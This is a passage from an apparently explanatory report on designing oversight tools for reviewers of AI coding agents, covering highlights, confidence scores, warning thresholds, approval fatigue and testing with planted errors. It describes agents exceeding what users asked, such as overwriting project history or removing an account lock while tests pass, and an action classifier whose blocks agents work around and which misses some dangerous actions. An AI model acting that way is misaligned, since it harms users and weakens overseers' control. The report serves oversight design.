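This problem does not show up in average accuracy. Each person in the unreliable group had ten correct arrows and two wrong ones, so by these figures they were right about 76% of the time with an arrow. That is still better than with no cue, so a team that measured only the average would have approved the arrow.

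The response times suggest that some people followed the wrong arrow without checking it carefully. People who overruled a wrong arrow took 41 seconds on average, while people who followed one took 11 seconds, about as long as when the arrow was right. Some of the errors were probably honest mistakes, since people had to compare look-alikes with a picture they remembered. But people made far more errors with a wrong arrow than with no cue, so memory can't be the whole explanation.

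The icon was safer because it showed people what to look for but not where, so they had to search for themselves and could compare each object with the picture. However, people were slower with the icon than with no cue. For our reviewer, a highlight on a particular line is equivalent to the arrow, and a reminder such as "check whether this change removes a security check" is equivalent to the icon.

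Unlike the work above, *Enhancing visual search performance* tested whether people would miss something important that had no cue. Its three experiments used a desktop display, a see-through headset and virtual reality. People searched for a routine target, which sometimes had a cue, and for a less expected, high-priority one, which never did. Cues made the search more efficient, but people again followed wrong ones. There was only a trend towards missing the high-priority target.

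### Computer marks on medical images

Before the current AI systems, radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that also marks suspicious areas. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane writes that US clinics adopted CAD on a large scale, but that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not show the expected benefit.

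Part of the difficulty is that cancers are rare in screening. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report one. Only 2% of the changes our reviewer checks are seriously flawed, which is close to the one-in-a-hundred condition.

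A correct mark helps people find a rare target. But in Kunar's earlier experiments, people missed many more cancers when the mark was in the wrong place or there was no mark. Drew and colleagues had found similar over-reliance in an eye-tracking study in which people searched for a letter T among letter Ls. Wrong marks did more harm when the T was rare and less when people had to click on a spot to see the computer's result, although the study didn't directly compare clicking with showing the marks automatically.

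Recent studies have tracked the eyes of radiologists using current AI. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The AI gave suspicious regions a score from 1 to 100. With the AI, the chance that a radiologist rated a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random healthy one (the AUC) rose from 0.93 to 0.97. The share of cancers they caught rose from 82% to 87%, though this could be due to chance.

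They also looked at the cancers for a second longer and covered less of the breast area, 9.5% instead of 11.1%. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which is true if the AI marks the right places. The averages combine cancers that the AI found with any that it missed.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, separately examined how readers performed on cancers that the AI missed. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme read 60 cases without AI, then read the same cases with AI at least six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed, and the readers' median detection rate for these fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

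Pesapane takes the eye-tracking data as evidence that readers' visual search contracted, though it contracted only slightly. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (brief pauses of the eyes on one spot) a second instead of 0.47. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain why detection fell by almost half. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

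This was a small pilot study, and every reader did the no-AI session first. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, far more than a clinic would accept. This high error rate doesn't necessarily make the result too pessimistic, since Yeh and Wickens found that people neglected more when cues were more reliable.

The readers didn't follow every wrong mark. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had marked as suspicious, they correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy mammogram on which the AI put three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged the case without AI, but two did so with it. The low scores may have reassured the readers, and a low score on a real cancer could do the same.

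Readers can also respond very differently to the same marks. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes around suspected lesions. The researchers placed the boxes themselves, marking 80% of the lesions. When a box correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists looked at it 1.3 seconds sooner. They also spent longer on the image and searched more of the lungs. In Gommers and colleagues' study, by contrast, radiologists covered less of the breast with AI and took about as long as without it.

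Twelve X-rays had a lesion with no box on it and no misleading box elsewhere. Two of the three radiologists did slightly better on these in the session with boxes: one identified eight lesions instead of seven, and the other seven instead of five. The third identified two instead of eight. Twelve images are too few to say much about any one reader, but an average over the three would have hidden the third radiologist's large decline.

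Suppose our reviewer uses a highlighter that marks three of the week's four flawed changes. If the reviewer catches 90% of marked flaws and, borrowing the mammogram figures, 39% of unmarked ones, they will catch 3 × 0.9 + 0.39, or about 3.1 flaws on average. Without highlights, they would catch 71% of the flaws, or about 2.8. The highlighter reduces the miss rate from 29% to 23%, but it also lowers the chance of catching the unmarked flaw from 71% to 39%, and the reviewer is the only protection against that flaw.

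### What calibration means

Some tools attach a confidence score to an item, with or without a mark. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. For example, if an agent gives each of 100 changes a 90% chance of being sound, the score is calibrated for that group if 90 are sound, but the agent is overconfident if only 70 are.

A score between 0 and 100 might not be a probability. Pesapane points out that a score of 87 from a radiology AI does not mean an 87% chance of cancer. It may mean only that the software rates the region as more suspicious than one that scored 60.

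Even calibrated scores can be useless. If an agent gave each of our reviewer's 200 changes a 98% chance of being sound, its scores would be perfectly calibrated, because 196 of the changes are sound. But the scores wouldn't help the reviewer find the four flawed ones. For that, they also need discrimination, which means that flawed changes generally get lower scores than sound ones.

Language models can produce confidence scores in several ways. The simplest is to ask the model for a number. Another is to use the probability that the model gave to each word as it wrote. Models often build a word from several pieces, called tokens, and one method averages the logarithms of their probabilities:

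`uncertainty = 1 – exp(average log probability)`

For a word made of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the uncertainty is about 13%. This measures how predictable the word was, not whether the statement is true. For example, an agent could assign a very high probability to every word of "tidy up the login code" even though the change it is describing removes the account lock.

A third approach is to have the model answer several times. If the answers disagree about a claim, the software marks it as uncertain. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring individual passages, reports that this approach misses false claims that the model repeats every time, because the measured uncertainty is then at its lowest.

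Our reviewer would also have trouble checking an agent's calibration. If an agent rates 150 changes as 99% likely to be sound, one or two should be flawed. If the true rate were 97%, four or five would be. The reviewer can count only the flaws someone has found, so an overconfident agent with a careless reviewer could look well calibrated for weeks.

### Whether people accept fewer wrong answers

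*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of showing uncertainty. The 192 participants, none of whom worked in medicine, received eight hard medical questions with answers from a language model. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links in an answer or search the web before deciding whether to accept it.

One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a bar with a single score that the model had given its whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw the words of the answer shaded red, with darker shading for words with lower probability.

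| Uncertainty display | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 83% |
| One score for the answer | 55% | 77% |
| A score for each argument | 52% | 82% |
| Shading on each word | 57% | 89% |

None of the displays reduced the share of wrong answers that people accepted. People who saw shaded words agreed with the model more often overall. The gap between how often people agreed with right answers and with wrong ones didn't differ reliably across the four groups, and neither did accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%.

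People who saw a single score or a score for each argument were less confident in their own final answers, though no more accurate. Those who saw the scored arguments also checked less, searching the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people without uncertainty information, and clicking fewer links. One participant said they hadn't verified the answer because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information".

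The experiment doesn't rule out useful confidence displays. Villavicencio and colleagues did not select answers based on the quality of their uncertainty scores, and they note that models are often overconfident even when the answer is wrong. A display can't warn people about errors that the scores don't detect. The three displays also differed in how uncertainty was calculated and drawn, so the experiment can't show that the level of detail caused the differences in results. At most, it shows that adding typical scores to a typical model's answers didn't help people reject the wrong ones.

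The evidence for hedging in words is better. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when the model began with "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal version, "there is an uncertainty, but...", was less effective. The first-person hedge may be harder to skim past, or it may sound more like a reason to doubt the particular answer. A hedge on every answer would probably lose its effect, so a model would need to hedge more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

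Telling people a system's overall accuracy doesn't necessarily help either. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* compared marks that were 33%, 67% or 83% accurate, with and without telling people the accuracy. People who knew the accuracy were slightly worse at distinguishing cancers from healthy tissue and more willing to report a cancer. Only the 83% marks helped people distinguish cancers from healthy tissue better than they did with no marks.

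### Starting with the least confident items

Overseers who can't check everything might use the AI's confidence to choose what to check first. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 12 people who had experience grading students' work in psychology or computer science. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

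Most of them began by regrading every answer and comparing the result with the AI's grade, which they found inefficient and frustrating. All four groups then looked for ways to sort or group the answers so they could concentrate on some of them. One psychologist wanted to "start with the things that AI has the lowest confidence in". Other ideas included filters and an average certainty for each type of exercise. These were preferences and paper sketches, and nobody tested whether the sorted list would help people find more of the wrong grades.

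Even with good scores, sorting can leave serious errors unread. Suppose our reviewer's agents give the following scores:

| Agent's confidence | Changes | Flawed | Share that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 150 | 2 | 98.7% |
| 96% | 50 | 2 | 96% |

These scores are almost perfectly calibrated, and they have some discrimination, since a change in the lower group is three times as likely to be flawed. If the reviewer has time to read only 50 changes, it makes sense to read the lower group, which contains two flawed changes, while a random 50 would contain one on average.

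But the other two flaws are in changes the reviewer never opens. One of them could easily be the deleted account lock, since the agent completed the task as it had interpreted it and the tests passed. The reviewer would miss at least half of the flaws, however carefully they read the 50 changes. Reading all 200 at 12 minutes each would be better if the reviewer then caught more than half.

As a compromise, the reviewer could read the least confident changes closely and check a random sample of the rest. With 30 hours for the lower group, the reviewer would have 36 minutes for each change. The remaining ten hours would cover 30 of the 150 confident changes at 20 minutes each. This sample would include at least one of the two flawed changes in about 36% of weeks. That is poor protection in any one week, but over a few months the team would learn how often confident changes are wrong.

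Scores influence how long people spend on each item even when the list isn't sorted. In *Suspicious minds* (Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman, 2020), 43 non-experts searched artificial images for clusters of bright specks like those in some mammograms. In one condition, each image had a score from 1 to 10 for how likely it was to contain a cluster. People spent over 10% longer on images with scores above 5 and over 5% less time on those with scores below 4. They also made more false reports on images with high scores.

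The scores didn't reliably change the share of clusters that people found. But very few images with clusters had low scores, so Du-Crow and colleagues couldn't measure how often people missed the clusters in those images. That miss rate is the most important number for an overseer, because a low score on an image with a cluster corresponds to a confident error by the AI.

### How precise to make a mark

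A designer can highlight a line, a function or a whole file. The experiment by Yeh and colleagues suggests that marking a rough position can be enough, at least on a simple display. With a rough mark, the reviewer also has to read the surrounding code, where they may notice something else, but this takes longer. People searched fastest with Warden and colleagues' arrow, but they were also most easily misled.

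A display can also combine a broad cue with a precise one. In *Enhancing visual search performance*, this helped most when the headset could show only part of the scene, because the broad cue showed people which way to turn. The combination also made people slightly more likely to follow a wrong cue. Similarly, a code review tool can flag a file in a list and then highlight a line in that file.

A sensible starting point for our reviewer's display would be to mark the function and name the risk, such as "this changes who can log in". This would give the reviewer a rough location and a description of what to look for. It would probably be slower than highlighting single lines, and none of these experiments tested it on code.

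### Graded or all-or-nothing marks

An all-or-nothing mark looks the same whether the software's confidence is high or low. A graded mark shows the level of confidence with a number, a colour or a size. Du-Crow and colleagues mention an earlier study in which non-experts found more targets with graded marks than with all-or-nothing ones. The targets were clusters of coloured dots, so the task was quite different from judging code.

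In their own experiments, when people clicked on a suspicious area, the software displayed a coloured circle with a confidence score if it had a mark there. People were more likely to accept marks with high scores, even when the marks were false. Averaged over three conditions, they accepted 87% of the true marks they uncovered and 68% of the false ones. The graded marks did not increase the share of clusters that people found, compared with searching unaided.

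So grades help only to the extent that they are accurate. If a team has checked that lines with higher scores contain more flaws, showing the score gives the reviewer useful information. Otherwise, an all-or-nothing mark at least avoids suggesting false precision. Deciding how suspicious a line must be to get a mark is a separate problem, which also arises with warnings.

With either kind, the designer has to decide how unmarked items should look. *SpanUQ* warns that people may assume unhighlighted text has been checked, and recommends avoiding visual conventions that imply this, such as a green tick. In the study of Magentic-UI, people who saw ticks were more confident when they accepted wrong answers. It would be safer to leave unmarked code plain and label it "not assessed", if that is true.

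### Judging before seeing the mark

The best-supported choice is to highlight items only after people have searched the image themselves. Kunar had people with no medical training look for cancers in 1,000 mammogram images, of which 100 contained one. The software marked 60 of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place for 20, and gave no mark for the other 20. In one condition the marks appeared with the image, and in another they appeared only after people had searched it. Showing the marks afterwards reduced the number of cancers people missed overall, without increasing false alarms.

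This worked because everyone saw the marks eventually. In another experiment, people could choose to see the marks after searching on their own, and did so on only 34% of trials. Du-Crow and colleagues found that people also made little use of marks on request, typically checking fewer than two areas per image. Supervisors might therefore not use an optional "show AI findings" button on many of the changes where it would have helped.

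However, people may search less thoroughly the first time if they know that the software will check the image after them. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study that found this safety-net effect: people covered less of the image when marks would appear after their first search than when no marks would follow. In Kunar's own comparison, searching first still led to fewer misses than seeing the marks immediately, so the effect seems to reduce the method's benefit without eliminating it.

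US rules for CAD required radiologists to view the image before seeing the CAD output, and Pesapane gives trainees the same advice for AI. When current systems should show their output isn't settled. According to RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*, Gommers's team went on to study whether AI information should appear as soon as a case opens or only on request.

The tool could hide all highlights and scores until our reviewer has recorded a first verdict, then show them automatically. If looking at the marks takes two minutes per change, the reviewer has ten minutes for the first reading instead of twelve. Recording a verdict would discourage a careless first reading and let the team see how often the marks changed the reviewer's mind, in either direction. The queue would also have to hide the risk score, at least for some changes, because a reviewer who has already seen "low risk"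 there is no longer judging the login change independently.

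## Setting warnings and approval requests

A highlight stays in the code until the reviewer gets to it. A warning interrupts the reviewer, and an approval request also holds up the agent until someone answers. Warnings and approval requests take attention every time they appear, so a designer has to decide how strong the evidence of a problem must be before the software shows either one.

### Why most warnings about rare flaws are false

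Suppose a detector scans our reviewer's 200 changes for serious flaws. At a lenient setting, it catches 90% of the flawed changes but also flags 10% of the sound ones. At a strict setting, it catches 60% and wrongly flags 1%. With 4 flawed changes and 196 sound ones, an average week looks like this:

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes flagged | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Sound changes flagged | 19.6 | 2.0 |
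| Total warnings | 23.2 | 4.4 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 16% | 55% |
| Flawed changes without a warning | 0.4 | 1.6 |

About five in six of the lenient setting's warnings are false, even though the setting seems accurate. This is because only 4 of the 200 changes are flawed. If 40 were flawed, 31% of its warnings would be false.

The positive predictive value is the share of warnings that are correct. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, argue that this share matters most for people's behaviour. People can learn it from experience, but they cannot directly observe the detector's hit rate or false alarm rate.

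Both settings could belong to the same detector. Signal detection theory measures how well a detector separates flawed changes from sound ones by its sensitivity, d′:

`d′ = z(hit rate) – z(false alarm rate)`

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. The lenient setting gives 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56, and the strict one gives 0.25 − (−2.33) = 2.58, almost the same. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and reducing both requires a more sensitive detector.

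### What a miss costs compared with a false alarm

The lenient setting adds 17.6 false alarms a week and prevents 1.2 misses, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

If each missed flaw takes ten hours to repair, as assumed earlier, the two settings require the same total time when a false alarm takes 41 minutes to dismiss. If our reviewer can dismiss one in 12 minutes, the lenient setting adds 3.5 hours of review a week and saves 12 hours of repairs.

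This calculation assumes that the reviewer investigates every warning and finds no flaws without one. If the reviewer investigated fewer than two-thirds of the warnings from the lenient setting, chosen at random, they would find fewer flaws than with the strict setting. The choice of setting therefore depends on how people respond to warnings that are mostly false.

### Compliance and reliance

Researchers who study alarms distinguish two ways of depending on a warning system. Compliance is acting on a warning when it appears, and reliance is not intervening when there is no warning. False alarms should reduce compliance, because people stop believing the warnings. Misses should reduce reliance, so people start checking for themselves and have less attention for their other work.

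In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether the two effects are separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge. Some had no aid, and others had a voice alert for gauge failures. One version was always right. Two others were right on 60% of the 80 trials, but one gave 32 false alarms and no misses, while the other missed 32 of the 40 failures and gave no false alarms.

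| Alert | Average time to respond to a failure | Time to respond after a correct alert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 seconds | – |
| Always right | 0.42 seconds | 0.41 seconds |
| False alarms only | 1.91 seconds | 1.69 seconds |
| Misses only | 0.88 seconds | 0.37 seconds |

Misses didn't make people slower to act on the alerts they heard. With false alarms, people took about four times as long to respond to a correct alert as they did with the perfect system. They also tracked the target less well while the alert was silent, probably because they kept looking at the gauge. False alarms therefore harmed both compliance and reliance, while misses harmed only reliance.

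Always preferring misses to false alarms would be risky. People with the miss-prone alert caught about 95% of the failures it missed, because they knew it missed many and could see the gauge. But our reviewer might not learn about a missed flaw until it caused trouble weeks later, and so could keep relying on a detector that misses too much.

It also isn't settled whether false alarms affect how much people rely on a system when it signals that all is well. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people trusted the system's green light about equally whether its alarms were mostly false or right half the time.

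### Letting people check a warning

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants, who did arithmetic tasks in a simulated chemical plant while an alarm system monitored containers of the product. The alarm always caught 80% of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The experimenters varied the share of alarms that were correct from 10% to 90% by changing only how common bad containers were.

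In the first experiment, people could not check whether an alarm was correct. When only 10% of alarms were correct, people acted on about 16% of them by the second half of the session. Of the 35 people whose alarms were correct half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. Ignoring alarms was a reasonable way to score points, since people lost the same number of points for a miss as for a false alarm.

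In the second experiment, participants could check each container, which took about eight seconds away from the arithmetic. Hardly anyone ignored alarms any more. People made the correct decision on 98% of alarms when 10% of the alarms were right, but on only 82% when 70% were right, because they accepted more alarms without checking.

All this checking reduced the amount of other work people completed. Those whose alarms were right half the time or less finished about 61 arithmetic tasks per session block, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Giving people another task to do at the same time changed how they responded to alarms, whereas making each check take 14 seconds had little effect.

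These results suggest that our reviewer, who can always open the code, may keep investigating warnings even if only 16% are right, especially if each warning opens the code at the relevant lines and gives its evidence. But the checks in these experiments took seconds and always gave the right answer. Checking a code change could take many minutes and still lead to the wrong conclusion, and the reviewer often has two other agents waiting.

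### The 70% figure

Designers sometimes use a rule of thumb that an imperfect aid is worth having only if it is right at least 70% of the time. The figure comes from a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how Wickens and Dixon calculated the figure and repeats their analysis with a different method.

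Wickens and Dixon drew 35 comparisons from 16 studies of people working with and without an imperfect aid. They usually scored a comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, –1 if it significantly worsened it, and 0 otherwise. They then fitted a straight line relating these scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

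Scores like these depend partly on how many people took part, because a small study can miss a real effect. Rein and colleagues used effect sizes instead, from 34 comparisons in 12 studies, and got this line:

`effect size (d) = 7.11 × reliability – 4.64`

It crosses zero at 65%, close to the original figure, but the confidence interval is much wider, from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only 24% of the variation in the effects. Two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two, there would be no crossing point to estimate.

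The figure is even less useful for rare flaws because these analyses define reliability as the share of all cases that the aid gets right, including every sound change that it correctly leaves unflagged. By this measure, our detector is 90% reliable at the lenient setting and 98% reliable at the strict one, which is also what a detector that never gave a warning would score.

Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with software that warns air traffic controllers about aircraft on conflicting paths. The software's score was well above the threshold if they counted every correct silence, but below the whole confidence interval if they counted none. If we didn't count correct silences, our detector would score 15% at the lenient setting and 40% at the strict one.

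They also looked for a minimum share of warnings that must be correct. That figure would be more useful to our reviewer's team, but they found no reliable relationship between the share of correct warnings and performance. The team therefore can't take a threshold from this research and has to test the detector by comparing how many flaws the reviewer catches with and without it.

A team also can't count on people to ignore a bad detector. People may keep depending on an unreliable aid even when they would do better without it, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007).

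### Warnings with several levels

A designer can use both a strict and a lenient threshold instead of choosing one. A likelihood alarm has different levels, such as amber for a possible problem and red for a probable one. Our detector could give a red warning for changes it flags at the strict threshold and an amber one for those it flags only at the lenient threshold.

| Level | Changes | Flawed | Share that is flawed |
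|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.4 | 2.4 | 55% |
| Amber | 18.8 | 1.2 | 6% |
| No warning | 176.8 | 0.4 | 0.2% |

These levels resemble the scores that some tools attach to items, except that the level can also determine whether the software interrupts the reviewer.

The evidence is mixed. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared an ordinary alarm with three-stage and four-stage systems, counting "no alarm" as a stage. People made the fewest wrong decisions with the four-stage system, and the three-stage system also improved on the ordinary alarm.

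A later experiment from the same laboratory, with 60 students, added an ordinary alarm with a strict threshold. Participants couldn't check whether an alarm was right. They got the best results with the strict alarm and missed the fewest problems, even though the alarm itself missed more problems than the other systems did. When the strict alarm went off, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 43% for the lenient alarm, and participants acted on it every time.

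In that experiment, the four-stage system did better than the lenient alarm, but the three-stage system had no reliable advantage. Ten of the 14 people with four stages mostly ignored the lowest level of warning, and half responded to nearly every warning at the next level up. Many were in effect using the four stages as a strict two-stage alarm.

These results favour a strict threshold when people can only accept or ignore each alarm. They apply less directly to our reviewer, who can investigate. Bad containers were also far more common (30%) than flawed changes are (2%), so even the lenient alarm was right much more often than ours would be.

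A reasonable compromise is to let only red warnings interrupt the reviewer. Amber changes are three times as likely to be flawed as an average change, so they could go into a separate part of the queue with extra reading time. If the reviewer starts skipping them, the system will perform like the strict setting, and the team should plan for 1.6 flaws a week that get no effective warning.

### Where to show a warning, and when to use sound

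HUD research offers some guidance on how to present a warning once the software triggers one. *Are Warnings Suitable for Presentation in Head-Up Display?* (Niu, Gao and Shi, 2024) combined the results of 33 articles on driving. Drivers reacted faster to a HUD warning than to one on a head-down display, but slower than to a warning they could feel, such as a vibration. HUD warnings had no general advantage over audible warnings.

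The warnings worked better in less critical situations and when the icon showed the specific hazard. The message "this change removes a limit on password attempts" is closer to such an icon than "high risk" is, and it gives our reviewer something definite to check.

*The Effectiveness of Unimodal and Multimodal Warnings on Drivers’ Response Time* (2025), a meta-analysis of 60 articles, found sizeable effects for both sound warnings (g = 0.98) and touch warnings (g = 0.77). The confidence interval for sound runs from 0.34 to 1.61, so we can't tell from these figures which is better.

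Pilots can miss alerts while using a HUD. *Pilots' Reactions to Different Types of Alerts When Using Head-Up Displays* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Hofer and colleagues in which 12 pilots using a HUD missed 9 of 36 alerts (25%) during approach and landing. Zheng and colleagues' summary of that study includes no miss rate for pilots without a HUD, so it doesn't show how many of the misses the HUD caused.

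In their own experiment, Zheng and colleagues had 12 captains fly an Airbus A320 simulator with a HUD and with head-down displays.

| Alert | Response time with a HUD | Response time head-down | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind shear | 3.56 seconds | 3.61 seconds | No |
| Engine fire | 3.98 seconds | 3.57 seconds | Yes |
| Landing gear fault | 5.42 seconds | 4.69 seconds | Yes |

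Zheng and colleagues attribute the delays to where the alerts appeared. The HUD had only one colour, so it marked urgent alerts such as wind shear with flashing or a special position. Pilots had to turn to a separate screen for the other two alerts. This explanation makes sense, but the engine fire also set off a bell and a spoken warning, which should have reduced the need to notice anything on a screen. All the pilots also used the head-down displays in the morning and the HUD in the afternoon, so tiredness could have contributed to the delays.

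Overall, the driving and flight results support putting a warning where the person is already looking. If our reviewer is reading code, a red warning should appear in the code pane, because a badge on the activity log's page could easily go unseen. Sound is more useful when the warning is urgent and the reviewer may be looking elsewhere, for example when an agent is about to delete a database. For a flaw in a finished change, a few seconds' delay does no harm, and a sound would distract the reviewer from the change they are reading.

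### Requests that people approve without reading

Requesting approval for every command is like setting a detector to its most lenient threshold, so that it flags every command, safe or dangerous. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, only one request in a thousand is worth refusing. Claude Code's original default was close to this.

The high approval rate alone can't show that people had stopped reading. Anthropic tested this more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

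Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Fatigue also can't be the main explanation for the misses, because about 83% of the testers who saw the command early approved it. Some may not have understood it, and others may have cared less because the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic was also testing a product it wanted to promote, so an independent repeat on people's own projects would be valuable.

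Many users turn off approval requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. A team that relies on approval requests should therefore find out how many of these requests users still see.

Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. A plan may be easier to judge, since it describes the whole task in ordinary language. But people can also reject a harmless plan because they want the work done differently, so the 39% isn't evidence that they notice dangerous plans.

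Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the job itself makes careful approval unlikely. For each request, the approver has to understand the command, predict its effects, and remember the agent's plan and what it has already done. Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding deliberate friction at important points, rotating approvers, and training them to recognise their own fatigue.

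They propose these but don't test them. In Anthropic's study, rotation might have kept testers near the early rate of 17%, which would still have let most of the dangerous commands through. Friction also has to be rare to work. Having to type a reason before approving could slow someone down once a day, but someone who had to do it fifty times a day would probably enter the same reason each time.

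### Asking less often and screening the rest

In auto mode, Claude Code sorts actions by risk before deciding whether to check them. Anthropic describes three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because people can review and undo them later.
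3. A classifier, which is another AI model, checks everything else, including shell commands and changes outside the project.

The classifier's two stages are a practical example of lenient and strict settings. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons more carefully about the same information.

| | Safe actions wrongly blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
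|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real actions by agents used by Anthropic employees. The second column comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, so the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

If 20 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the first stage alone would block about 867 actions, of which 19 (2%) would be dangerous. Both stages together would block about 57, of which 17 (29%) would be dangerous. Adding the second stage would therefore remove about 800 false alarms but let two more dangerous actions through.

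A false alarm is also less disruptive here, because usually no person has to deal with it. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for another way to do the task. Claude Code brings in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Because software handles most false alarms, a team can set the classifier to block more readily, accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

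The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it that a dangerous command is fine. Anthropic found that the classifier did worse on the test of overstepping when it also saw the agent's messages and the results of its actions. This result is about software, but the same design is worth trying with people. An approval request could show our reviewer the original task, the exact command and what it would affect, and leave the agent's justification until afterwards.

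In the tester study, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only 6 that it allowed, so adding these testers' approval to the screening would have caught very little more. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. That comparison is weaker evidence, because people may choose different modes for different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm.

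Anthropic says that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) doesn't give an agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

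The user is the best person to settle such a question, so these are good cases for an approval request. Our reviewer's team could let routine actions run, screen the rest, and ask the reviewer only about actions that are hard to undo and that the task didn't clearly call for. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* divides the work similarly, using auto mode for coding but reviewing each step when the work affects other teams.

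None of this would stop the flawed login change. Deleting the account lock is an ordinary edit to a file inside the project, which makes it a second-tier action that goes ahead without screening. In auto mode, the reviewer has to find that kind of error in the finished code.

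## Testing whether overseers catch planted errors

A planted error is one that someone deliberately inserts into the work to test whether overseers find it. For example, a team can delete an account lock to see whether our reviewer notices.

Teams more often judge a display by average performance and by whether people like it, but the HUD studies suggest that these measures aren't enough to decide whether to approve it. Pilots in the 1980 simulator study flew more accurately with the HUD, and most of Long's pilots preferred head-up instruments, but both groups were slower to respond to the jet on the runway when using the head-up display.

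In *Improving Evaluation and System Design Through the Use of Off-Nominal Testing*, Foyle and Hooey (2003) proposed testing new systems under unexpected conditions as well as normal ones, because a system that does well in the laboratory may still fail in use.

### Planning the test

A team could test our reviewer's display in six steps.

1. Choose errors from the list of events that the reviewer must notice, and decide in advance what counts as catching each one.
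2. Plant them in otherwise ordinary changes with no outward sign. The tests should pass, and the summary should read like any other.
3. Keep the errors rare, and count how many sound changes people reject. Someone who rejects everything would catch every error.
4. Record each person's first planted error separately from later ones.
5. Give each display to a different group of people, and use the same errors with every display.
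6. Afterwards, tell participants which errors the team planted, and ask what they noticed.

Planted errors should be plausible, because people catch absurd ones more easily. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) pooled studies in which pilots received faulty instructions from air traffic control. When the instructions came only as text, pilots missed 54% of the impossible ones, such as an order to climb to an altitude below their own, and 85% of those that were possible but wrong, such as an order to turn onto an occupied taxiway. The deleted account lock is more like the taxiway order because the code still runs, whereas a change that broke the whole login page would be too easy to catch.

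Each display needs its own group of participants because people who have met one unexpected event are more alert to the next. Across the studies that Hooey and colleagues pooled, pilots missed 48% of first unexpected events and 29% of later ones. If everyone tried both displays, the one they used second would look better than it was.

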